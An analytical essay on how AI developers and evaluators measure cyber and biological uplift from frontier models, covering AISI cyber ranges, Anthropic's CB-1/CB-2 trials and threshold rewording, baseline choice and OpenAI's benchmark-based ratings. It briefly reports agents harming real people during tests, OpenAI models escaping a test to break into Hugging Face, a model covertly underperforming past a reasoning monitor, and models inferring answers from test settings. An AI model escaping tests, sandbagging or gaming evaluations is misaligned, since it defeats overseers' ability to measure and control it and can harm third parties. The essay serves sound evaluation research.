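Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. The company described a leap in cyber skills, which sceptics thought was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the model's skill at finding software weaknesses and its skill at developing exploits for known ones.

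Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploitation. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, or used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to full marks.

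The index compares models with other models, so it can't say whether seven months of progress lets a given attacker do anything new.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities looks more dramatic. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. If effort had risen as much as discoveries, an older model might have found as many. A fair comparison would have included a control group with the older model and the same budget.

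One of the better checks was on curl, widely used software whose maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. curl is among the most heavily audited code in the world, so Mythos would probably find more elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in exploitation was real, but that the gain in discovery on a fixed budget was unclear. It also thought Mythos produced fewer false alarms overall, which matters because somebody has to check every report.

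### Practice targets without defenders

Capture-the-flag exercises usually test one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network on which an attacker must chain many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. AISI warns that its ranges were easier than real networks, since they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

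That can make an enormous difference over a long attack. Suppose an agent always completes the 32 steps if nobody is watching. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, its chance of finishing is

0.95³² ≈ 19%

At 10% per step, the chance falls to about 3%. An attacker with a perfect score on an undefended range could therefore still fail often against a fairly ordinary security team.

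Cheap attacks offset some of this protection. An agent with a 19% chance against each of ten separate networks has about an 88% chance of getting into at least one. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays may be content with that, while a spy who needs one particular network would not be. (The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but defenders who catch the first attack may warn the others.)

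By May, a newer version of Mythos had completed both of AISI's ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the leading models had also reached the limit of AISI's shorter tasks. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times out of 12. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

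The result shows that agents can defeat targets that weren't built to be broken into, but the test was not against a defended company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats: the range had automated protection but no security team to respond, some standard protections were off, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

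Ranges can also understate the danger. Zero Energy had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, neglected systems that accumulate in real companies. A human could also have steered the agent or paid for longer runs. In an earlier evaluation, AISI had given agents internet access because an attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its riskiest tests and tightened that access. These safety rules were clearly necessary, but they may also take away something a real attacker could use.

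Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, and accept that such tests will cost far more to build. The results will also depend on how good the defenders are, so evaluators will have another human baseline to measure.

### Help to defenders

An uplift study of attackers doesn't measure how much the same model helps defenders. In biology, developing a vaccine takes much longer than getting an answer from a model, but in cybersecurity a defender can use the same model on the same day to search a system for weaknesses before an attacker does. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, therefore includes possible help to defenders among the things a dangerous-capability test should measure.

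CSIS gives examples of AI helping defenders. AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. These cases show that defenders benefit, but not by how much, because there was no comparison group. In a small exercise on its own cloud systems, AISI found that methods with more human involvement gave more conclusive and usable results.

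The two kinds of uplift don't simply cancel out. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 10% succeed, which is 100 successful attacks. A new model doubles the attempts to 2,000, spread evenly over all organisations. Half of the organisations use the model for defence, and the success rate of attacks on them falls to 5%. The other half do nothing, and the success rate of attacks on them rises to 15%.

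| | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that use the model for defence | 50 | 50 |
| Organisations that do nothing | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

The first group is no worse off, but the second suffers three times as many attacks. Whether a release does net harm depends on how quickly organisations adopt the model and fix the vulnerabilities it finds, and no trial of attackers measures that. This is also a reason to give defenders a new model early, as Anthropic did with Glasswing.

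### From test scores to expected damage

Developers want to know how much harm a model would add, and a benchmark score doesn't tell them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect the two for nine kinds of attack. (Jair Aguirre, who led RAND's report on the human trial, is among the authors.) Their models estimate the yearly damage from each kind:

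expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these four factors for a world with little or no use of AI, based on past cases, threat data and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two cyber benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by 30%, the expected damage rises to about $2.9 million (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.86), but a trial that measured only the chance of success would find an uplift ratio of 1.3.

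Errors multiply in the same way. If each factor could rise by 0% to 70%, the total could stay the same or rise more than eightfold. Murray and colleagues handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the range an expert thinks plausible and multiplies the values together. This gives a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

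The models showed uplift from the leading AI systems of the time in seven of the nine scenarios. The uplift wasn't consistently larger for low-skilled attackers than for skilled ones, so the results don't support the pattern RAND saw in novices. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

That advice is sensible, because translating a benchmark score into a change in attackers' success relies on judgement rather than measurement. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The language models' estimates of uplift were often lower than the human experts'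 and were given with more certainty.

Better evidence exists for some of the factors. RAND's trial measured the chance of success for novices with a chatbot, and its follow-up showed how little another attempt by an agent would cost. Anthropic has data on who misuses its models. Among the people it observed using AI for cyber operations, the share it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. The rise could reflect more dangerous users or better detection, and the two can't be distinguished without a control group. These data are still closer to the behaviour of real attackers than a benchmark score is.

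The scores are also becoming less informative. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview essentially saturated Cybench, so a risk model that relies on that benchmark would produce the same estimate for Mythos Preview as for any stronger model released since.

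## Anthropic's trials with experts and the choice of baseline

An AI agent's cyber skills can be tested on a practice network without human participants, but biology has no equivalent, so Anthropic still recruits people to test its models. The uplift ratio it reports fell from 2.53 in 2025 to about 1.7 in 2026. Anthropic changed the task, the kind of participant and the control group between these trials, and its Claude models did not become less helpful over that period.

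### Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The participants were contractors supplied by the firms SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans with a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

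Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Those ratios correspond to average scores of about 63% and 42% if the control group averages 25%, the baseline Anthropic used for its threshold.

With groups this small, the evidence for Opus 4's lead is stronger than the evidence for Sonnet 4's. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's lead over the control group would run from about 18 to 58 points. The interval for Sonnet 4 would run from about 3 points worse than the control group to 37 points better. A score of 63% means that a plan earned 63% of the rubric's marks, not that it had a 63% chance of working.

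Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4. Anthropic therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections against misuse and theft.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic now judges its models against two chemical and biological thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

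CB-2 covers novel weapons. Few people have the expertise to develop one, and Anthropic regards that scarcity as the main barrier. A model reaches CB-2 if it can provide that expertise, so that a well-resourced team could take a weapon from design to use without recruiting a world-leading specialist.

The CB-1 threshold implies a comparison between a person who has the model and the same person working alone, which measures uplift in the usual sense. CB-2 instead implies a comparison between the model and a specialist the team might otherwise have hired.

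Anthropic has stopped trying to determine whether its models pass CB-1. It says this is hard to be confident about for any given model, so it treats its leading models as if they pass and applies the ASL-3 protections. Another CB-1 trial is therefore unlikely to change a release decision, and most of the argument is now about CB-2.

### PhD biologists and a virology protocol

For Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, Anthropic had participants write laboratory protocols instead of acquisition plans, and recruited biologists with PhD-level training instead of contractors. The biologists, who had no background in biological weapons or defence, had 16 working hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical failures", any one of which would ruin the procedure.

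Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, gives these results:

| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The control group in the newer trial was six people who had only the internet, and the Opus 4.5 trial had its own control group of 11. Mythos Preview's users wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but nobody produced a complete one. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, no fewer than the best one written with Opus 4.6.

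Anthropic reported an uplift ratio of 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Summaries of the Mythos Preview trial give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7, though Anthropic's written account concentrates on critical failures. Mythos Preview helped less than Opus 4.5 as measured by the ratio, but its users made fewer critical failures. The control groups could easily account for the lower ratio. If the six people in the Mythos Preview control group had averaged 0.33 instead of 0.37, the ratio would have been 1.94. The Opus 4.5 groups also had four days to complete their 16 hours, while the later groups had three.

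A single critical failure ruins the procedure, so the share of protocols with no failures matters more than the average number of failures. If failures occurred at random, about one protocol in 735 would have none at an average of 6.6, and one in 74 at an average of 4.3, so this modest-looking improvement would make a flawless protocol ten times as likely. Anthropic's benchmark for concern is an average below 1.8, and at 1.8 about one protocol in six would be flawless. The real failures seem to have been more evenly spread, so the true chances were probably lower. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

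The biologists don't seem to have added much, since the model alone averaged slightly fewer failures than people using it. The same happened with some of the novices' biology questions.

In a separate trial, ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed, and found technical gaps in even the best ones. They also noticed that the model would elaborate a user's unworkable idea without questioning it, and thought the results were in line with those from earlier models.

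### Why the judgement on Mythos 5 was less clear

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, which has some of those filters lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers both, places the model below the CB-2 threshold but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

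The strongest opposing evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six PhD biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

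That is weak evidence because there were only six teams. If specialist training made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, and they could occasionally do so even if specialists had a modest advantage. Every team also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far apart the two groups would have been without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested this estimate by doing the work without AI.

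Two other trials had more mixed results. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, reported moderate to high uplift in planning a biological attack, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven PhD chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, though three is a very small control group. The plans made with the model looked plausible on paper, but the model couldn't solve the physical problems of producing anything at scale.

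Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that experts considered new, and because its judgement was poor. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and continued anyway. Anthropic also couldn't test any of the designs in a laboratory, so it didn't know whether they would have worked. Anthropic still thought that the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, and that it could "materially increase" an expert team's chances of success. It gave only vetted users access to the model's most advanced biology abilities.

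Anthropic was more definite about the successor, released as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, determining that it did not cross CB-2 and describing its gains as modest. When the crop exercise was run again with five biologists, the specialists finished slightly ahead, although the graders couldn't reliably tell whose work was whose. This reversed the earlier order, as one would expect with so few teams. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but their opinions can't substitute for a measured baseline.

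Anthropic's expert reviewers rate uplift from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Under the rule Anthropic set out for Mythos Preview, a model shows plausible signs of CB-2 if at least three experts, and at least a third of the panel, give it a 4. No expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two chemists gave it a 3 and another gave it a 0.

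The gap between those chemists is a reason for caution about the whole method. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that the decision depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. Automated tests, which Anthropic considers necessary but not sufficient for models of this class, can't easily replace them.

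The latest version came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with strong biology safeguards on Fable and a verification programme for organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research. Readers can't tell from these restrictions whether the model is above or below the CB-2 threshold, because Anthropic imposed similar ones on two models it had placed below it.

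### The new wording of CB-2

Anthropic has revised CB-2. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new version among the policy changes since the February report, but the June system card for Mythos 5 had already used it.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who receives it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
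| Possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Catastrophic |

Anthropic had said in April that the threshold's old wording, read very literally, covered Mythos Preview and many other models, since anything that makes a scientist more productive is a significant help. The company said it had always meant a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably rewrite the threshold to match.

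That is a reasonable explanation, but the change still affected the outcome. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5 says that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds very much like an admission that the model had crossed the threshold under the old wording, but it isn't one under the new wording. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws the same contrast from the August report, in which Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift but finds that they do not meet the new threshold.

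In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the new threshold covers only one way a model could help, which is by replacing scarce experts. Suppose a team already has its specialist, and a model raises the team's chance of success from 10% to 20%. The model has replaced nobody, so it could stay below CB-2 despite doubling the risk from that team. The objection seems right, but the new threshold is stricter for Anthropic in one respect, because the harm no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19.

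Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5 without waiting for it to cross the threshold. This limits the practical damage, but it also means that the threshold didn't trigger the decision. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks. These levels would at least make decisions between the red lines more predictable. Somebody would still have to judge when a bottleneck had shrunk enough, probably from the same small trials and expert ratings. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but hadn't asked for one.

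### What each baseline answers

Suppose people try to repair an antique clock, and 36% of them succeed with a new AI model. These are invented success rates for similar people with other kinds of help:

| Compared with | Success rate | Uplift ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet with all AI blocked | 8% | 4.5 | 28 points |
| Ordinary internet, including AI search | 14% | 2.6 | 22 points |
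| Best open-weight model | 24% | 1.5 | 12 points |
| The developer's previous model | 32% | 1.1 | 4 points |
| A professional clockmaker on the phone | 60% | 0.6 | −24 points |

A press release could truthfully say that the model more than quadruples success, that it barely improves on what came before, or that it is far less helpful than a human adviser, because each statement compares the model with a different baseline.

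A baseline of internet access without AI shows how much AI has changed what people can do. It is the best baseline for tracking AI's total effect over several years, and the one Anthropic says it has in mind. In its Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it measures uplift against "tools available in 2023", when models were much weaker. A control group recruited in 2026 only approximates this baseline, even with AI tools blocked, because much of the web contains AI-generated text and participants may have learned things from chatbots before the trial.

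An **ordinary internet** baseline measures what the model adds for someone who would otherwise search the web as most people now do. The result is realistic but changes over time. In the clock example, leaving the search engine's AI switched on cuts the ratio from 4.5 to 2.6 for the same new model. Two trials a year apart can therefore show falling uplift even though the models are improving. If a trial describes its control group only as "internet only", readers can't tell which of these two baselines it used.

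Using **the previous model** as the baseline shows what the latest release changes, which helps in deciding whether old safeguards are still strong enough. But it assumes that people could have used the old model for the same purpose. Trials usually compare versions without safeguards, while the released version of the old model may refuse dangerous requests. If it does, a would-be attacker never had that 32% chance, and an uplift of 4 points understates what the new model would give them if its safeguards failed.

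Comparing a new model with the best open-weight model shows how much a company achieves by restricting its own model. If the open model is equally helpful, restricting the new one prevents little, at least for people who can run the open one. The result can soon go out of date. If an open model reaches 36% six months later, the new model's uplift over it drops to zero, even though people still repair the clocks at the higher rate.

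Using **a human adviser** as the baseline tests whether the model can replace someone who is hard to recruit. CB-2 concerns exactly this question, and Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4 answers it roughly. However, the reviewers compare the model with an imagined specialist rather than a real adviser. The baseline is also very demanding. The new model in the table falls well short of a clockmaker but still raises the success rate from 8% to 36% for people who don't know a clockmaker.

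The choice of baseline should depend on the decision it will inform. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights needs the open-weight comparison, while a government asking whether AI has made society less safe needs the comparison without AI. A single "uplift" figure can't serve both purposes, and a developer that reports only the smallest of the five figures will look safer than one that reports the largest.

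### How small steps disappear

Comparing each model only with its predecessor creates the "boiling frog" problem that a practitioner described in Paskov and colleagues' interviews. Low statistical power makes this worse, because every trial may miss the small increase in uplift from one model to the next, even as those increases add up.

Suppose the clock repairers' success rate was 8% without AI, and each of seven releases added 4 points, bringing it to 36%. For each release, the developer runs a trial with 100 people using the new model and 100 using the old one. Such a trial has only about a 9–16% chance of detecting a 4-point gain. If the developer also requires a gain of at least 10 points, as a rule like Amazon's would on a percentage scale, no single release would count even if the developer measured its gain perfectly. The developer would most likely publish a series of reports finding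 no meaningful uplift. A single trial comparing the seventh model with the internet without AI would almost certainly detect the 28-point gain.

Anthropic's experience shows how this could happen unintentionally. The graders of the Mythos Preview scenarios found the results consistent with earlier models, and the company described Mythos 5.1 as a modest improvement on Mythos 5. These findings may well be right, but they only compare each model with recent ones. The policy's emphasis on 2023 tools is a good safeguard against drift, provided the company keeps running trials that measure the full improvement over those tools. The human tests it reported for Mythos 5.1 did not include a group working without the model.

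A developer needs both a fixed baseline, to measure how much the danger has grown, and a recent one, to measure how much of that growth came from a particular release.

### Experts or novices

Researchers also disagree about whose uplift to measure. Anthropic's trials have moved towards trained scientists, while Active Site and Amazon chose people with little training. Studies define "expert" differently, which makes them harder to compare. Anthropic's system card calls its PhD chemists "non-expert" because they had no weapons background, but they would be experts by most other studies' standards.

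One argument for studying experts is that they are already closest to dangerous ability, so a small amount of help could be enough. They also know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. In support of this, Anthropic's reviewers found that users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them forward.

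There is also evidence that capable people have the motive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The paper adds that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The company's safeguards are therefore weakest against the people most able to use the information they obtain. Anthropic also concedes that a determined state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biology abilities, for example by stealing the model.

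The argument for studying novices is that far more people have an undergraduate degree than have worked for years on dangerous pathogens, and a lack of skill may have kept some of them from causing harm. Experts may gain little that matters from a model, because a capable team could do the work anyway. Anthropic accepts that experts can already find credible routes to catastrophic harm without a model. On this view, models add the most risk by giving some chance of success to people who had none.

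Tacit knowledge partly determines how many novices a model could bring that far. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can succeed at difficult practical work, but it doesn't show how many people tried and failed, and making an explosive is a different task from growing a virus. Active Site's laboratory trial is better evidence of how often beginners succeed.

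Whether models enable experts to finish a project before novices depends on what the models learn first. Imagine a project with ten hurdles, ordered from the most to the least widely understood. An expert can clear the first eight alone and a novice the first three. If each new model lets any user clear one more hurdle than before, the expert can finish with the second model and the novice with the seventh. A trial that counted only novices' finished projects would record no successes for the first six models, even though experts could finish from the second onward.

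Models might instead learn to clear the hurdles in order, starting with those that require common knowledge. A model that can handle the first eight then takes the novice from three to eight but doesn't help the expert. When a later model can handle all ten, both become able to finish at the same time. Studying experts then gives no early warning, and partial progress among novices is the better signal.

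The reviews of Claude partly support both views. The models are good at combining published knowledge and poor at producing new ideas, which suggests that they learn to overcome common hurdles first. But no expert knows every field. Reviewers of Mythos Preview said that it could compress weeks of reading across disciplines into one session and that it helped most where they knew least, though one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors in subjects they don't know. A virologist who is new to another necessary field could benefit early from what specialists in that field commonly know.

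Novices are better subjects for trials on known weapons, because the knowledge is largely published and CB-1 is explicitly about people with basic training. Trials with PhD biologists still give a rough upper limit, since if they can't write a workable protocol with a model's help, undergraduates with the same model probably can't either. For novel weapons, the evidence has to come mainly from experts, because novices would fail for so many other reasons that their results would be no evidence about the model. But experts are scarce and expensive to recruit, which is a large part of why Anthropic's most important judgements rest on groups of three, six or ten people.

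## How OpenAI infers uplift without a new human trial

OpenAI ran one of the first uplift trials, on GPT-4, but it now judges new models mostly without recruiting participants. The biology part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cites "previous wet-lab uplift studies" and reports no new trial comparing people with and without the model. OpenAI bases its ratings mainly on tests of what the model can do by itself, then infers from the scores how much the model would help a person. It took much the same approach to GPT-6.2 in November.

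### What the thresholds ask

OpenAI's thresholds differ in whether they mention a user at all:

| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives novices meaningful help to create known severe threats | Removes existing bottlenecks to attacks |
| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | Finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploits them without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such systems |

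The High level for biology is defined entirely by how much a model helps a person, so only a comparison of people with and without the model can measure it directly. The Critical level for biology covers both helping an expert and a model working alone. In the Critical level for cybersecurity, a person's only role is to give the model "a high level desired goal". A capability test therefore suits the Critical level for cybersecurity well but the High level for biology poorly.

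### The four tests behind the High rating

OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work to decide whether GPT-6 Astra should count as High in biology. It based the passing marks, which it calls indicative thresholds, on the scores of human experts. For three of the sets, the mark is roughly the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. For the tacit knowledge set, the mark is a consensus score based on the experts' most common answers.

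| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused some questions, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get a conservative upper bound. Astra passed three of the four tests under this scoring, but would have passed two if refusals were counted as wrong answers.

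The outcome depends on the tacit knowledge test, whose two scores are consistent with 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its own scores, and that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also a pass. Counting refusals as correct is sensible for a safety decision, but it makes scores hard to compare over time, since a model that refused every question would get 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some scores to stricter safety training rather than greater ability.

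The expert baselines also come from small groups, with 19 scientists for published protocols and 12 for unpublished ones. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three of them.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for the High level and slightly better on those for the Critical level. OpenAI rated it High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, the same as GPT-6 Astra.

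### From a test score to a person's success

To conclude from these scores that a model gives novices meaningful help, one has to accept four things:

1. The score reflects what the model can really do.
2. The test covers a skill whose absence holds novices back.
3. A novice can get that skill out of the model and use it.
4. The novice couldn't have got similar help elsewhere.

A score can be wrong because the model refuses, has seen the questions before, or underperforms on purpose. OpenAI tested the last possibility by telling Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Astra was following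 instructions, so this isn't evidence that it held back on the biology tests. Mowshowitz nevertheless has the same worry about GPT-6.2's scores.

OpenAI presents the link between the tests and a novice's difficulties as a hypothesis. It thinks one of the main bottlenecks is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Active Site's trial only partly supports this, because the recount traced many of the cloning failures to unworkable plans. The questions are also less ambiguous than laboratory work. In OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a set of 100 routine tasks from November 2026, the company says that benchmarks built on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, with its failed experiments and conflicting observations.

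Testing a model alone does not show whether a novice can use what the model knows. The gap between novices' scores and those of the models they used varied so much across biology tests that no fixed discount converts a model's score into its users' score.

The High threshold compares a novice who has the model with a novice who doesn't, but OpenAI compares the model with experts and doesn't measure what novices could do without it. Beating most experts at troubleshooting suggests that the model could replace an adviser the novice lacks, but it doesn't show how far the novice would have got with a search engine or an older model.

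Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four statements, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 41% sure of the conclusion (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). These numbers are invented, but an inference can easily be weak even if each of its several steps is plausible.

### The precautionary reply

OpenAI says that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High and that laboratory trials may eventually change this. It doesn't claim to have proved uplift. The reasoning goes back to 2025. In July of that year, the *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that OpenAI would treat the product as High in biology. OpenAI says in a 2025 system card, whose text ConductAtlas tracks for changes, that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but has chosen to be cautious.

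This is a good answer to most of the objections above. If missing a danger does far more harm than a false alarm, a 41% chance of real uplift is ample reason to add safeguards. Question sets are also much quicker to rerun than a laboratory trial. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published less than two months after the Astra card, covers a life-sciences model and includes many of the same biology tests.

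Caution leads to refusals for legitimate researchers. It has also made the High rating less informative. OpenAI was still giving its leading models this rating 16 months after July 2025, so the rating is little help in judging how much more dangerous the latest one is. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests behind the rating may be saturated, meaning they can no longer tell strong models apart, and is considering retiring them. Anthropic reached a similar position when it stopped trying to determine whether its models pass CB-1. For both companies, the open question in biology is now whether their models reach the higher threshold.

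### Why caution doesn't settle the Critical level

For the Critical level, OpenAI instead reasons from low scores. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four tests, so OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. If that conclusion were wrong, a dangerous model would have too few safeguards.

All four tests ask the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments, three of them unpublished. For tasks that the public model might refuse, OpenAI also tests a version trained to be helpful without refusing. These are the best scores that either version of Astra achieved:

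| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How well engineered protein variants perform | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How proteins from viruses and their hosts interact | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear in an evolving laboratory system (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The rows use different scales, so their scores can't be compared. The first test's score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the model put every variant in the right order and 0 means its order was no better than random. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. Astra scores 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 0.529.

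Nobody has observed the score at which a model starts to help an expert do something catastrophic. OpenAI says setting thresholds for the three newest tests is difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompting or longer runs might improve a model's performance. A score above a threshold therefore shows that the model has passed it, but a score of 0.528 doesn't show that the model's real ability is below 0.600.

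The four tests are also narrow, because they are all about design. With the help of a workshop of 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, OpenAI identified five bottlenecks for this level: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. An expert team that already had a design could get a lot of help with its laboratory work from a model that failed all four tests.

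Two tests that OpenAI has retired show how a score can mislead. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins bound to a target. OpenAI didn't tell it that exactly one always did, but some interim versions of the model worked this out from the name of a setting in the test environment. A model that knew this could score about 20% by guessing, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, zero for Astra and a threshold of 30%. In the other test, OpenAI graded DNA designs with a prediction program instead of a laboratory experiment, so a model could raise its score by learning the program's mistakes.

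### Exploratory tests in the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used for each threshold from "additional informational assessments". Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights three new tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. They cover some of the bottlenecks that the design tests leave out, but all three measure capability rather than uplift, because no user takes part.

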